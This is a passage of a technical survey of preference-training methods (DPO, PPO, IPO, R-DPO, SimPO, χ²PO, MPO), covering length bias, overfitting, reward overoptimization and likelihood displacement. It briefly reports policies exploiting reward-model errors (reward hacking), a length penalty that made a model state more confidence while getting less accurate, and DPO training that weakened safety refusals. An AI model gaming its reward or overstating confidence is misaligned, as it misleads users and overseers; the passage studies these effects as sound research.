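| Llama 2 13B, chat | 23.5%, 452 | 25.5%, 487 | 26.3%, 461 | 26.1%, 484 | 26.4%, 471 | 28.2%, 449 |
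| Llama 3 8B, base | 8.4%, 167 | 12.6%, 235 | 12.2%, 155 | 14.6%, 200 | 10.0%, 194 | 16.8%, 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 38.3%, 326 | 40.2%, 393 | 41.1%, 318 | 40.8%, 368 | 39.1%, 374 | 44.0%, 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 7.6%, 173 | 10.2%, 204 | 8.8%, 168 | 10.9%, 187 | 12.1%, 181 | 12.1%, 155 |
| Qwen2 7B, chat | 34.1%, 373 | 35.6%, 437 | 38.9%, 365 | 37.1%, 399 | 35.1%, 430 | 40.9%, 356 |

R-DPO and LD-DPO shortened answers the most. LD-DPO's answers were shorter than even the SFT model's in all six cases, and R-DPO's were in five. SamPO shortened answers less but had a higher win rate than DPO in all six cases, compared with four for R-DPO and three for SimPO.

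However, the comparison favours LD-DPO because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of its κ and picked the best for each model, but used a single α for R-DPO and a single pair of settings for SimPO. R-DPO's α was 0.05, ten times the value that worked on MultiPref. Better tuning of R-DPO and SimPO could well narrow the gap.

### A test with human labels

*BA-DPO* (2026) tested some of these corrections on MultiPref, in which 227 people made 30,847 judgments. It also proposed a correction that learns the size of the length bias, θ, from the labels while training the policy. It adds $\theta(\delta_c-\delta_r)$ to the margin in the DPO loss, where δ is 1 for a response with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other and 0 otherwise. As in R-DPO, a pair gets less weight if the longer response won and more if the shorter one did.

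The paper also checked how well each policy's implicit reward predicted new human labels. The "gap" below is the reward's accuracy on pairs that differed greatly in length minus its accuracy on other pairs. A large positive gap suggests that the model uses length to predict what people prefer.

| | Qwen2.5 0.5B: tokens | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 289 | – | 310 | – |
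| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.10 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |

SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's on the smaller model and about the same length on the larger one. This and the Reddit result suggest that SamPO does not reliably shorten answers, though it often improves them.

R-DPO removed 77% and 89% of the length that DPO had added, but its gap became negative. The paper concludes that R-DPO reversed the bias, making the model prefer the shorter response on these pairs. That is plausible, but the negative gap is indirect evidence. The annotators favoured long answers, so a model with no length preference would also disagree with them more often on pairs where length differed.

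BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and left a gap close to zero. The labels cannot show whether half is the right amount. The paper proves that votes can reveal how annotators' biases differ, but not how much bias they share. If all annotators favour long answers, the votes look the same whether long answers are better or the annotators are equally biased towards them. Choosing α in R-DPO or κ in LD-DPO therefore requires a judgement about how much to value length.

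### When another bias takes over

Correcting length bias can also strengthen a different bias. When the α of 0.02 sharply shortened R-DPO's answers on MultiPref, 70% of them used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% for DPO and 58% for the SFT model. The annotators liked formatting about as much as length, so adding headings and bold text could still match their preferences when the penalty discouraged longer answers.

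Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it with reinforcement learning, training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They tried penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence that the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
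| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. This is probably because expressions of doubt add length and reward models tend to score them poorly, so removing them is an easy way to reduce the penalty.

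The paper also proves that no score based on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere. To tell them apart, developers have to sample from the trained policy and measure other features too, such as confidence and agreement with the user. None of the 30 published corrections in the paper's survey, including R-DPO, came with enough evidence of this kind. According to the survey, R-DPO is also one of five corrections for which true quality fell in at least one setting.

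The GRPO experiment used one small model, one reward model and fairly strong penalties, so it shows that a length penalty can do serious harm but doesn't establish that it usually does.

### Length control with PPO

PPO developers can subtract α per token from the reward model's score, as Lamparth and colleagues did with GRPO. R-DPO comes from the same penalized objective, so under ideal conditions the two would produce the same policy. In practice, PPO applies the penalty to answers the policy has just generated, so developers can watch the average length during training and adjust α if the length drifts. Offline R-DPO applies the penalty only to pairs in the dataset, so developers have to generate answers separately to measure their length, and often have to start again with a different α.

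Developers can also correct the reward model's length bias before PPO starts. Fein and colleagues gave reward models concise and verbose versions of the same correct answers and averaged the models' internal activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents verbosity. Removing this direction from the activations before the model calculates its score reduced the length bias without clearly harming accuracy. The method worked for an older reward model that favoured long answers and for newer ones that favoured short ones, and it required no retraining.

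Correcting a reward model for length can also fail. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four modern reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher. When the researchers used one of these reward models to pick the best of several answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Fein and colleagues' method did better, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

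DPO is harder to correct than PPO when the labels come directly from people, because it has no separate reward model to adjust. This difference mostly disappears when a reward model supplies the labels, because developers can correct its scores before they create the pairs, as Shinoda and colleagues did with their length penalty. DPO training runs also need less compute, which makes it easier to try several values of α than with PPO.

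None of these studies compared DPO and PPO under the same length correction. Shortening DPO's answers is not hard, since R-DPO and LD-DPO often made them shorter than the SFT model's. Reaching a chosen length is harder with offline DPO, because training does not measure the length of the answers the model writes.

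## Overfitting to the preference labels

DPO can keep lowering its loss on a preference pair by widening the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, however far this takes the policy from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that β stops constraining the optimal policy when all the labels for a pair agree. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so this condition is nearly always met.

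### Why one label has no finite optimum

Consider a single pair, and let $h$ be the log-ratio gap, which measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer the chosen response and that the dataset has enough labels for the pair to reflect this. The DPO loss is then lowest when $\sigma(\beta h) = p$, which gives

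$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With β at 0.1 and a true preference of 80%, the optimal gap is 13.9, which makes the policy's odds of writing the chosen response over the rejected one about a million times the reference model's. That is a big change for a preference that one person in five doesn't share, but it is finite, and raising β to 0.5 reduces the gap to 2.8.

When a pair of responses has only one preference label, the chosen response is preferred in 100% of the observed comparisons. DPO fits this share with $\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probability ratios relative to the reference model. No finite gap makes $\sigma(\beta h)$ equal to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and at the optimum the rejected response has a probability of zero for every value of $\beta$.

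Collecting a few more labels per pair gives limited protection against overfitting because the labels are often still unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all agree 52% of the time, and five will 33% of the time. An 80% split is not unusually even, since two random people would agree on such a pair 68% of the time, not far below the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers. A single label has a one in five chance of favouring the response that most people like less, in which case the optimal policy never writes the one most people prefer.

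Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect using three abstract actions instead of responses, with one preference label for each of the three possible pairs. The labels were all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged to always choosing the top-ranked action at every regularization strength they tried.

The gap doesn't become infinite in a language model. The weight on a pair shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit that its margin, βh, grows, so the gap soon grows very slowly. A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so conflicting labels on similar pairs partly cancel out. But the gap can still become much too large. With β at 0.1, it is about 46 by the time the weight on a pair falls below 0.01. A preference of 80% justifies a gap of only 13.9. The harm depends on how long training lasts, and only experiments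 can measure it.

### How a reward model can protect PPO

The reward model in PPO-based RLHF uses the same loss and labels as DPO, so a perfect fit would also make its rewards infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the reward model's loss has a minimum, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. These similarities do not explain why PPO might overfit less.

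They argue that reward models underfit in practice. Suppose a reward model is trained on only one label for a pair, but similar pairs in the data lead it to predict a preference of 80%. The reward difference is then 1.39 rather than infinite. PPO balances this reward against a KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the optimal gap is 13.9, and developers can reduce it by raising β.

With two stages, developers can also limit each one separately. They can stop training the reward model early and still run PPO for a long time. In DPO, the policy and the reward are the same model, so fitting the labels more closely always changes the policy more.

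This protection has limits:

- The reward model can overfit. InstructGPT's did so within a single pass when the team shuffled its pairs.
- A moderate reward difference can still produce a large gap if β is small. With β at 0.1, a difference of 3 gives an optimal gap of 30.
- A finite reward can still be wrong, and PPO will then train the policy to exploit the error.

In practice, a short DPO run gives some of the same protection because it leaves the implicit reward underfitted. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test their explanation. Their experiments used three or four abstract actions and no reward model.

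### IPO's finite target

To fix the problem, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). They start from a general objective, which maximizes the average of some function of the preference probability, minus the usual KL penalty. RLHF and DPO correspond to using the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper limit. On this scale, going from 95% to 98.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 80%. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss for a pair is

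$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5. If the gap grows beyond that, the loss rises again and training reduces it. When several labels for the same pair disagree, the optimal gap becomes $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. The table compares the optimal gaps for DPO and IPO with β at 0.1.

| Share of labels favouring one response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
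| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100%, including any single label | Infinite | 5.0 |

IPO's gap is smaller than DPO's in every row. It is about a quarter of DPO's for nearly even preferences and a smaller fraction for clearer ones. IPO with β at 0.1 therefore restrains the policy at least as tightly as DPO with β at 0.4. If IPO overfits less in an experiment that uses the same β for both methods, the reason may only be its tighter constraint, and a larger β would also reduce overfitting in DPO.

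### Rising accuracy and worsening responses

He and colleagues looked for overfitting with Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF. They measured how often DPO's implicit reward agreed with human labels on held-out pairs, and how often GPT-5.2 preferred the policy's responses to the reference model's. As the policy moved further from the reference model, agreement with the human labels kept rising, but the win rate against the reference model rose and then fell.

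The DPO model was still getting better at recognizing which of two existing responses people preferred, even as the responses it wrote were getting worse. This is not overfitting in the textbook sense, because a model that had memorized its training labels would do worse on new ones.

The curves plot both measures against KL divergence, and the points appear to come from runs with different values of β, not from successive passes over the data. They therefore show the danger of too weak a constraint, but not that a well-tuned run soon deteriorates. In the DPO run that He and colleagues used to compare costs, the win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%.

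He and colleagues ran the same test on GRPO with a learned reward model. The reward and the win rate rose together, with no decline in the range they tested. This supports the idea that a separate reward model and fresh responses give some protection, although it doesn't show which of the two matters, and PPO might behave differently from GRPO. When compared at the same KL divergence, DPO had the higher win rate at low divergences and fell behind only at larger ones.

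*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), co-authored by two of DPO's inventors, reports a similar pattern in summarization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human-ranked summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

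With all three losses, win rates first rose with KL divergence and then fell. In most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak constraint, the win rate peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then declined as the policy kept changing. A judge's bias toward longer answers can also produce an early peak, however. The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. Larger models were more resistant, and the largest declined little or not at all with IPO. Tests with Gemma 2 2B and on HH-RLHF showed similar trends.

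The SLiC results complicate the argument about infinite gaps. SLiC's loss, $\max(0,\, 1-\beta h)$, reaches zero at a gap of $1/\beta$, or 10 when β is 0.1. Beyond that gap, a pair no longer affects training. Yet SLiC performed about as well as DPO and declined in a similar way, so a finite target for each pair is evidently not enough to prevent the problem. Rafailov and colleagues attribute much of it to the fact that preference pairs barely constrain the probability of responses outside the dataset.

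They also found that neither the training loss nor the implicit reward accuracy predicted the win rate well. IPO's accuracy seemed weakly related to its win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. Among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship. A developer who chose the DPO checkpoint with the best accuracy could easily pick one that writes worse responses than an earlier checkpoint.

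More labels can also improve responses without improving accuracy. When He and colleagues trained on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of HH-RLHF, accuracy levelled off at around half the dataset, while win rates kept rising.

### PPO's record

Researchers first studied this kind of decline in detail in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimized policies to score well on the smaller models. Those scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

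$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. The score peaks when $\log d = a/b - 1$. Beyond that point, moving further from the reference model makes responses worse.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same curve to their results for DPO, IPO and SLiC, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the curve. The fit therefore shows that both kinds of training produce a similar rise and fall, but not that the cause is the same. PPO's policy can exploit errors in the scores of its new responses, whereas offline DPO does not score new responses.

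When developers use DPO's implicit reward to score new responses, the policy can exploit that reward too. In He and colleagues' tests of Ultra-DPO, giving this reward a weight of 0.03 produced a final win rate of 87.8%. At 0.05, the win rate reached 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%, and at 0.10 it ended at 2.2%. The implicit reward was also a rather poor guide to the policy's own responses, agreeing with GPT-5.2 on 60% of pairs after a fifth of a training pass and on 55% by the end.

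In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and PPO on arithmetic puzzles. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, for example turning 2, 3, 4 and 6 into 24. A program checked the answers, so the labels were never wrong. After SFT, the model solved 43.5% of new puzzles of familiar types and 8.8% of puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of target and number count.

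In the DPO training data, every chosen response was a correct solution and every rejected one was a failed attempt. DPO still needed a large β to remain stable on familiar puzzles, and even with the best β it did no better than SFT on unfamiliar ones. Label noise can't have caused these problems, since there was none. IPO was less sensitive to β, but the paper contradicts itself on whether IPO did better than SFT on unfamiliar puzzles.

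When PPO used the true reward, accuracy kept improving on both kinds of puzzle. With a learned reward model, accuracy rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, because the policy had learned to produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. These runs had no KL penalty, which makes the decline less surprising. Zhang and colleagues report that a strong penalty prevented the model from learning, while a weak one did not stop the decline.

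The reward model was much weaker on unfamiliar puzzles. When it chose from five answers to a familiar puzzle, 60% of its choices were correct, compared with 62% for a perfect selector. With 20 answers to an unfamiliar puzzle, the figures were 13% and 27%. So an imperfect reward model can protect PPO from overfitting to individual labels and still mislead it badly on new kinds of answers.

PPO also has no single best stopping point. In a longer PPO run in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, different benchmarks peaked at different epochs.

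### Losing skills that the labels don't cover

Preference training can also damage abilities largely unrelated to the preference data. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on data for a particular skill, then trained it for one pass on HH-RLHF. They used HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a short description, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The table also includes their method, Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO), which continues to train on the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data.

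| Accuracy | SFT | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

DPO lost 4 to 6 percentage points on each test. IPO did no better on mathematics, so its finite target didn't protect these skills. Over the same training, DPO's scores rose by 4 to 7 points on TruthfulQA, which is closer to what models learn from HH-RLHF.

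Jiang and colleagues call this overfitting, but forgetting may be a better word. In another experiment, where the SFT stage used the chosen responses from HH-RLHF instead of data for a particular skill, DPO raised HellaSwag accuracy from 77.3% to 82.0%. DPO seems to have eroded what the model had recently learned from specialized data rather than its general ability to do the task.

The paper did not test PPO, so it doesn't show that DPO causes more forgetting than PPO. PPO can cause forgetting too. The InstructGPT team found that its PPO models got worse at some public language benchmarks, and mixed pretraining data into PPO training to counter this.

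### Stopping earlier and raising β

The remedy that takes the least compute is to train for less time. In Rafailov and colleagues' weakly constrained runs, a quarter of a pass over the data gave better results than a full pass, while the tuned DPO run by He and colleagues lost almost no performance by finishing its pass. One pass is therefore a sensible initial upper limit, with several checkpoints along the way. The number of passes is only a rough guide, because the learning rate, β and dataset size also affect how far the policy moves.

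Early stopping works only if developers can tell when responses start to get worse, and loss and held-out accuracy can keep improving after that point. Developers therefore need to generate responses at each checkpoint and have people or a model judge them, preferably with some control for length. They should also test any skills they want to preserve. These checks add a little of the computation for generating responses that offline DPO otherwise avoids, but far less than PPO requires.

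Raising β doesn't change DPO's optimum for a pair with one label, since the optimal gap is infinite either way, but it does slow the policy's drift. A margin of 5 corresponds to a gap of 10 when β is 0.5 and 50 when β is 0.1, so a pair loses its influence much sooner at the higher β. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, β clearly affected the KL divergence at the end of training with all three losses. This fits the theory, because the training was short and none of the runs came near the optimum.

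Setting β too high also prevents useful learning. Win rates rise before they fall, so a policy that has hardly moved from the reference model has gained little. Developers therefore have to tune β together with the length of training.

### Does IPO do better in practice?

IPO has the clearest theoretical case, but its results are mixed. The best evidence for it comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who found it less prone to decline than DPO or SLiC. Their version used a target of $1/\beta$, twice the original, so its advantage did not come from an especially small target.

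Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, compared online versions of IPO and DPO. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize news articles, tuned each method's regularization separately, and used PaLM 2 as the judge. IPO's summaries won 61% of comparisons with DPO's.

Infinite gaps cannot explain that result, because DPO also had a finite optimum there. A preference model gave a probability for each pair instead of picking one response, and each pair entered the loss in both orders, weighted by that probability. Developers can do something similar offline by treating every label as uncertain. For example, if they assume each label has a 90% chance of being right, DPO's optimal gap is 22 with β at 0.1.

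Calandriello and colleagues also found that the two methods performed similarly with weak regularization, but that IPO's scores dropped much faster as regularization increased. This drop is expected from the smaller gaps in the table above. At a coefficient of 5, IPO's target gap is at most 0.1, so training barely changes the policy.

He et al. tuned offline DPO and IPO separately, which is fairer than comparing them at the same β. After training on HH-RLHF, their win rates against the SFT model were almost the same (84.3% for DPO and 84.5% for IPO). On UltraFeedback, IPO's length-controlled win rate was 72.4%, compared with 68.7% for DPO. On HelpSteer3, with a Llama 3.1 model, DPO was slightly ahead, at 65.8% to 64.8%. IPO is worth trying, but it may not improve on a DPO run with a well-tuned β and a good stopping point.

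IPO can also learn too little. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with SFT on HH-RLHF, DPO raised average benchmark accuracy from 58.3% to 62.0%, while IPO raised it only to 59.1%. They held the training settings constant, so a smaller β might have helped IPO.

### Adding an SFT term

Another approach is to add a loss term to DPO that trains the model to imitate good responses. If this term uses the chosen responses, it helps keep their probability from falling. But it doesn't limit how far the rejected response's probability falls, so the optimal gap for a single label is still infinite.

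MPO instead applies the term to the original SFT data, so the model keeps training on the examples it learned from. In the results above, MPO preserved almost all of the SFT model's accuracy on MATH and improved on it for HellaSwag and GSM8K. The improvements suggest that some of the benefit came from more training on relevant data. MPO also uses a different preference loss from DPO, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT term. Jiang and colleagues did not try different weights for the term, and they warn that repeating the SFT data could cause overfitting to it.

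For a developer worried about forgetting, this is still the most direct of the solutions considered here. It requires the SFT data and adds computation for every extra example, but it can also replace the reference model, as it does in MPO.

### Changing how pairs count

MPO's preference loss comes from importance sampling, a way of estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. It treats a pair as a choice between two actions, and increases the policy's probability of making the choice that people preferred:

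$$q = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}$$

The weight on each pair's gradient is $q(1-q)$. If $q$ is 1%, the weight is about 0.01, whereas a logistic loss on the same quantity would give 0.99. Pairs whose label strongly contradicts the model therefore have little effect on MPO training. This should reduce the influence of mistaken labels, but it also means the model learns little from pairs where the label is right and the model is badly wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that this made training slow, and suggest starting with the logistic weighting and switching to $q(1-q)$ later. Without its SFT term, the MPO loss would still keep falling as $q$ approached 1.

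χ²PO, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues introduced in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), makes large increases in probability harder to justify. Where $z$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$ and χ²PO's is $\beta(z+\log z)$. Suppose that β is 0.1, the true preference is 80%, and training changes only the chosen response. DPO's optimum makes that response a million times more likely, while χ²PO's makes it about 12 times more likely.

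χ²PO's change to DPO does much less to stop training from suppressing a response. If only the rejected response's probability changes, DPO's optimum makes that response a million times less likely, and χ²PO's optimum still makes it about 400,000 times less likely. With a single label, the rejected response's probability would still go to zero unless developers also capped the margin.

### Ensembles

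With PPO, developers can train several reward models and lower the reward for responses that the models score differently, since such differences suggest that the scores are unreliable. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any one model. Using several models doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same biased labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

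Ensembles are less convenient for DPO because the policy supplies the implicit reward, so an ensemble of rewards requires training several policies. Training five policies would take about five times as much computation as training one. This would remove much of DPO's computational advantage over PPO, so it makes sense to try a larger β and earlier stopping first.

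## What happens to responses outside the preference data

DPO's loss on a pair depends only on the relative probabilities of two responses, but a language model spreads its probability over an enormous number of them. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The data contain one comparison, in which A was preferred to B. A policy with probabilities of 72%, 8% and 20% makes A nine times as likely as B, and so does a policy with 9%, 1% and 90%. Both have the same DPO loss, although the second policy nearly always writes C, which nobody has judged.

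This problem can occur without the infinite gaps described under overfitting, because training could keep the gap between A and B modest and still move most of the probability to C.

### What the loss permits

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use an extreme version of this example to argue that DPO has bad solutions that PPO rules out. Their reference model gives the first two responses 50% each and the third 0%. If the policy gives the first two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

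$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

which reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time is therefore optimal. PPO can't produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

The example completes the proof that the policies PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the data are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. The rest follows from DPO's derivation. If a reward model fits the preference pairs as well as possible, the optimal PPO policy for it has an implicit reward equal to the reward model's score, apart from a shift that cancels within each pair. That policy's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, and no policy can have a lower one, because every policy's implicit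 reward is itself a possible reward model. So every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss, including any that exploit errors in the reward model.

The claim that DPO has extra solutions depends on the reference model giving the third response zero probability. Language models give every response some probability, however small. If the reference model gave the third response 1%, the policy that writes it 90% of the time could be optimal for PPO too. With β at 0.1, the reward model would only have to score the third response 0.61 higher than the first. A comparison between the first two responses gives a reward model no information about the third, so a reward model with this error would fit the data equally well. For realistic reference models, neither method's objective rules out the bad policy.

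The theorem also concerns only the minimum of the loss. As Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *3D-Properties*, it does not explain how such policies would emerge during training.

PPO's practical advantage is that it samples from the policy. If the third response becomes more common, PPO soon generates it, scores it and applies the KL penalty to it, whereas offline DPO does none of this. Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks that chose among eight responses to each of eight prompts. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept their probabilities low. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. The effect was much milder than in the three-response example.

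### When the chosen response loses probability too

DPO training often lowers the average log-probability of even the chosen responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss can still fall because the log-probability of the rejected responses falls further. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as rewordings of the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

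Razin and colleagues produced both kinds in a very simple setting. They trained models to answer in one word whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected word. The table shows how far the preferred word's probability had fallen at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred and rejected words | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
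|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Variants of "yes" and "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

There was only one pair, so conflicting pairs can't explain these results, and overlapping text can't explain them either. IPO gave similar results, so a finite target for the gap doesn't prevent displacement.

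This happens because of how a language model computes probabilities. It represents the text so far as a vector, and each word in its vocabulary also has a vector. A word's score is the dot product of the two, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Whatever the two word vectors have in common, including most of their negative meaning, cancels out.

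Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives 1, so training moves the text's vector in the positive direction. A move of 2 changes the words' scores by −4, −2 and 2. If their probabilities started at 5%, 85% and 10%, they end at 0.1%, 13% and 86%. "No" is now about seven times more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but the model usually answers "Yes".

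This outcome is not inevitable, because real vectors have many more dimensions and training also changes the words' own vectors, which raises the score of "No" directly. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred word tends to lose more when its vector is more similar to the rejected word's, and that the words that gain the most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's.

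### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, the model's internal vectors at each position matter as well. Razin and colleagues add these up over the chosen response to get $H_c$ and over the rejected response to get $H_r$, then define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The derivation makes the big simplification that training can change each internal vector freely, but experiments supported its predictions. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost, while in the groups with low scores the chosen responses gained probability.

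Similar wording did not predict displacement in the same test, which is somewhat surprising because pairs that differ by only a few characters can produce displacement. The blog post *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)* describes a case in which training on one pair of worked answers about the volume of a box lowered the probability of both. The answers were identical except that the chosen one gave 600 cubic centimeters and the rejected one 500.

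When two responses begin with the same text, DPO's upward and downward pushes on that text cancel exactly. The post's suggestion that DPO can't tell which tokens matter when responses overlap therefore can't be true of that text. A more likely cause of the displacement is that the model represents the digits 5 and 6 similarly, so separating them takes a large update that also disturbs the text around them. The displacement was mostly harmless here. The model answered 100 at the third training step, but after 3,100 steps it gave the correct answer, in different words from either response.

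### Harmful and harmless cases

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two models that already refused most unsafe requests to refuse more. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as better. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose the better one. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts.

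Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never". Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses also raised them, but by less. The responses in the dataset came from the models' own output, so sampling from the starting model does not by itself prevent catastrophic displacement. But the dataset was an extreme case, with only unsafe prompts and mostly near-ties. Razin and colleagues note that DPO's success at general instruction-following suggests displacement there is often benign.

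Yan and colleagues provide evidence that the probability of chosen responses can fall even when training gives the best results. They trained Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems. The chosen responses came from either the model itself or the dataset's solutions, and the rejected ones came from either the model or a weaker Qwen model. GPT-4 then judged how many answers were fully correct.

| Source of chosen / rejected responses | Change in chosen log-probability per token | Change in rejected | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
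|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Model / model | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Dataset / model | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| Model / Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% | 80.2% |

The chosen responses lost probability only when both responses in a pair came from the model, and that setting had the best score on MATH and tied for the best on SuperCLUE-Math. A 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with larger differences in accuracy. This fits Razin and colleagues' theory, since two responses from the same model are usually more alike than responses from different sources. A fall in the chosen responses' probability is therefore a reason to inspect the model's output, but it doesn't prove damage.

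Yan and colleagues attribute displacement to an imbalance in the gradients. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability grows very large, while the derivative for the chosen response shrinks. Liu and colleagues used the same ratio of derivatives to explain verbosity. Both explanations are weak because the two log-probabilities always have equal weight in the update. *3D-Properties* likewise reports in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size.

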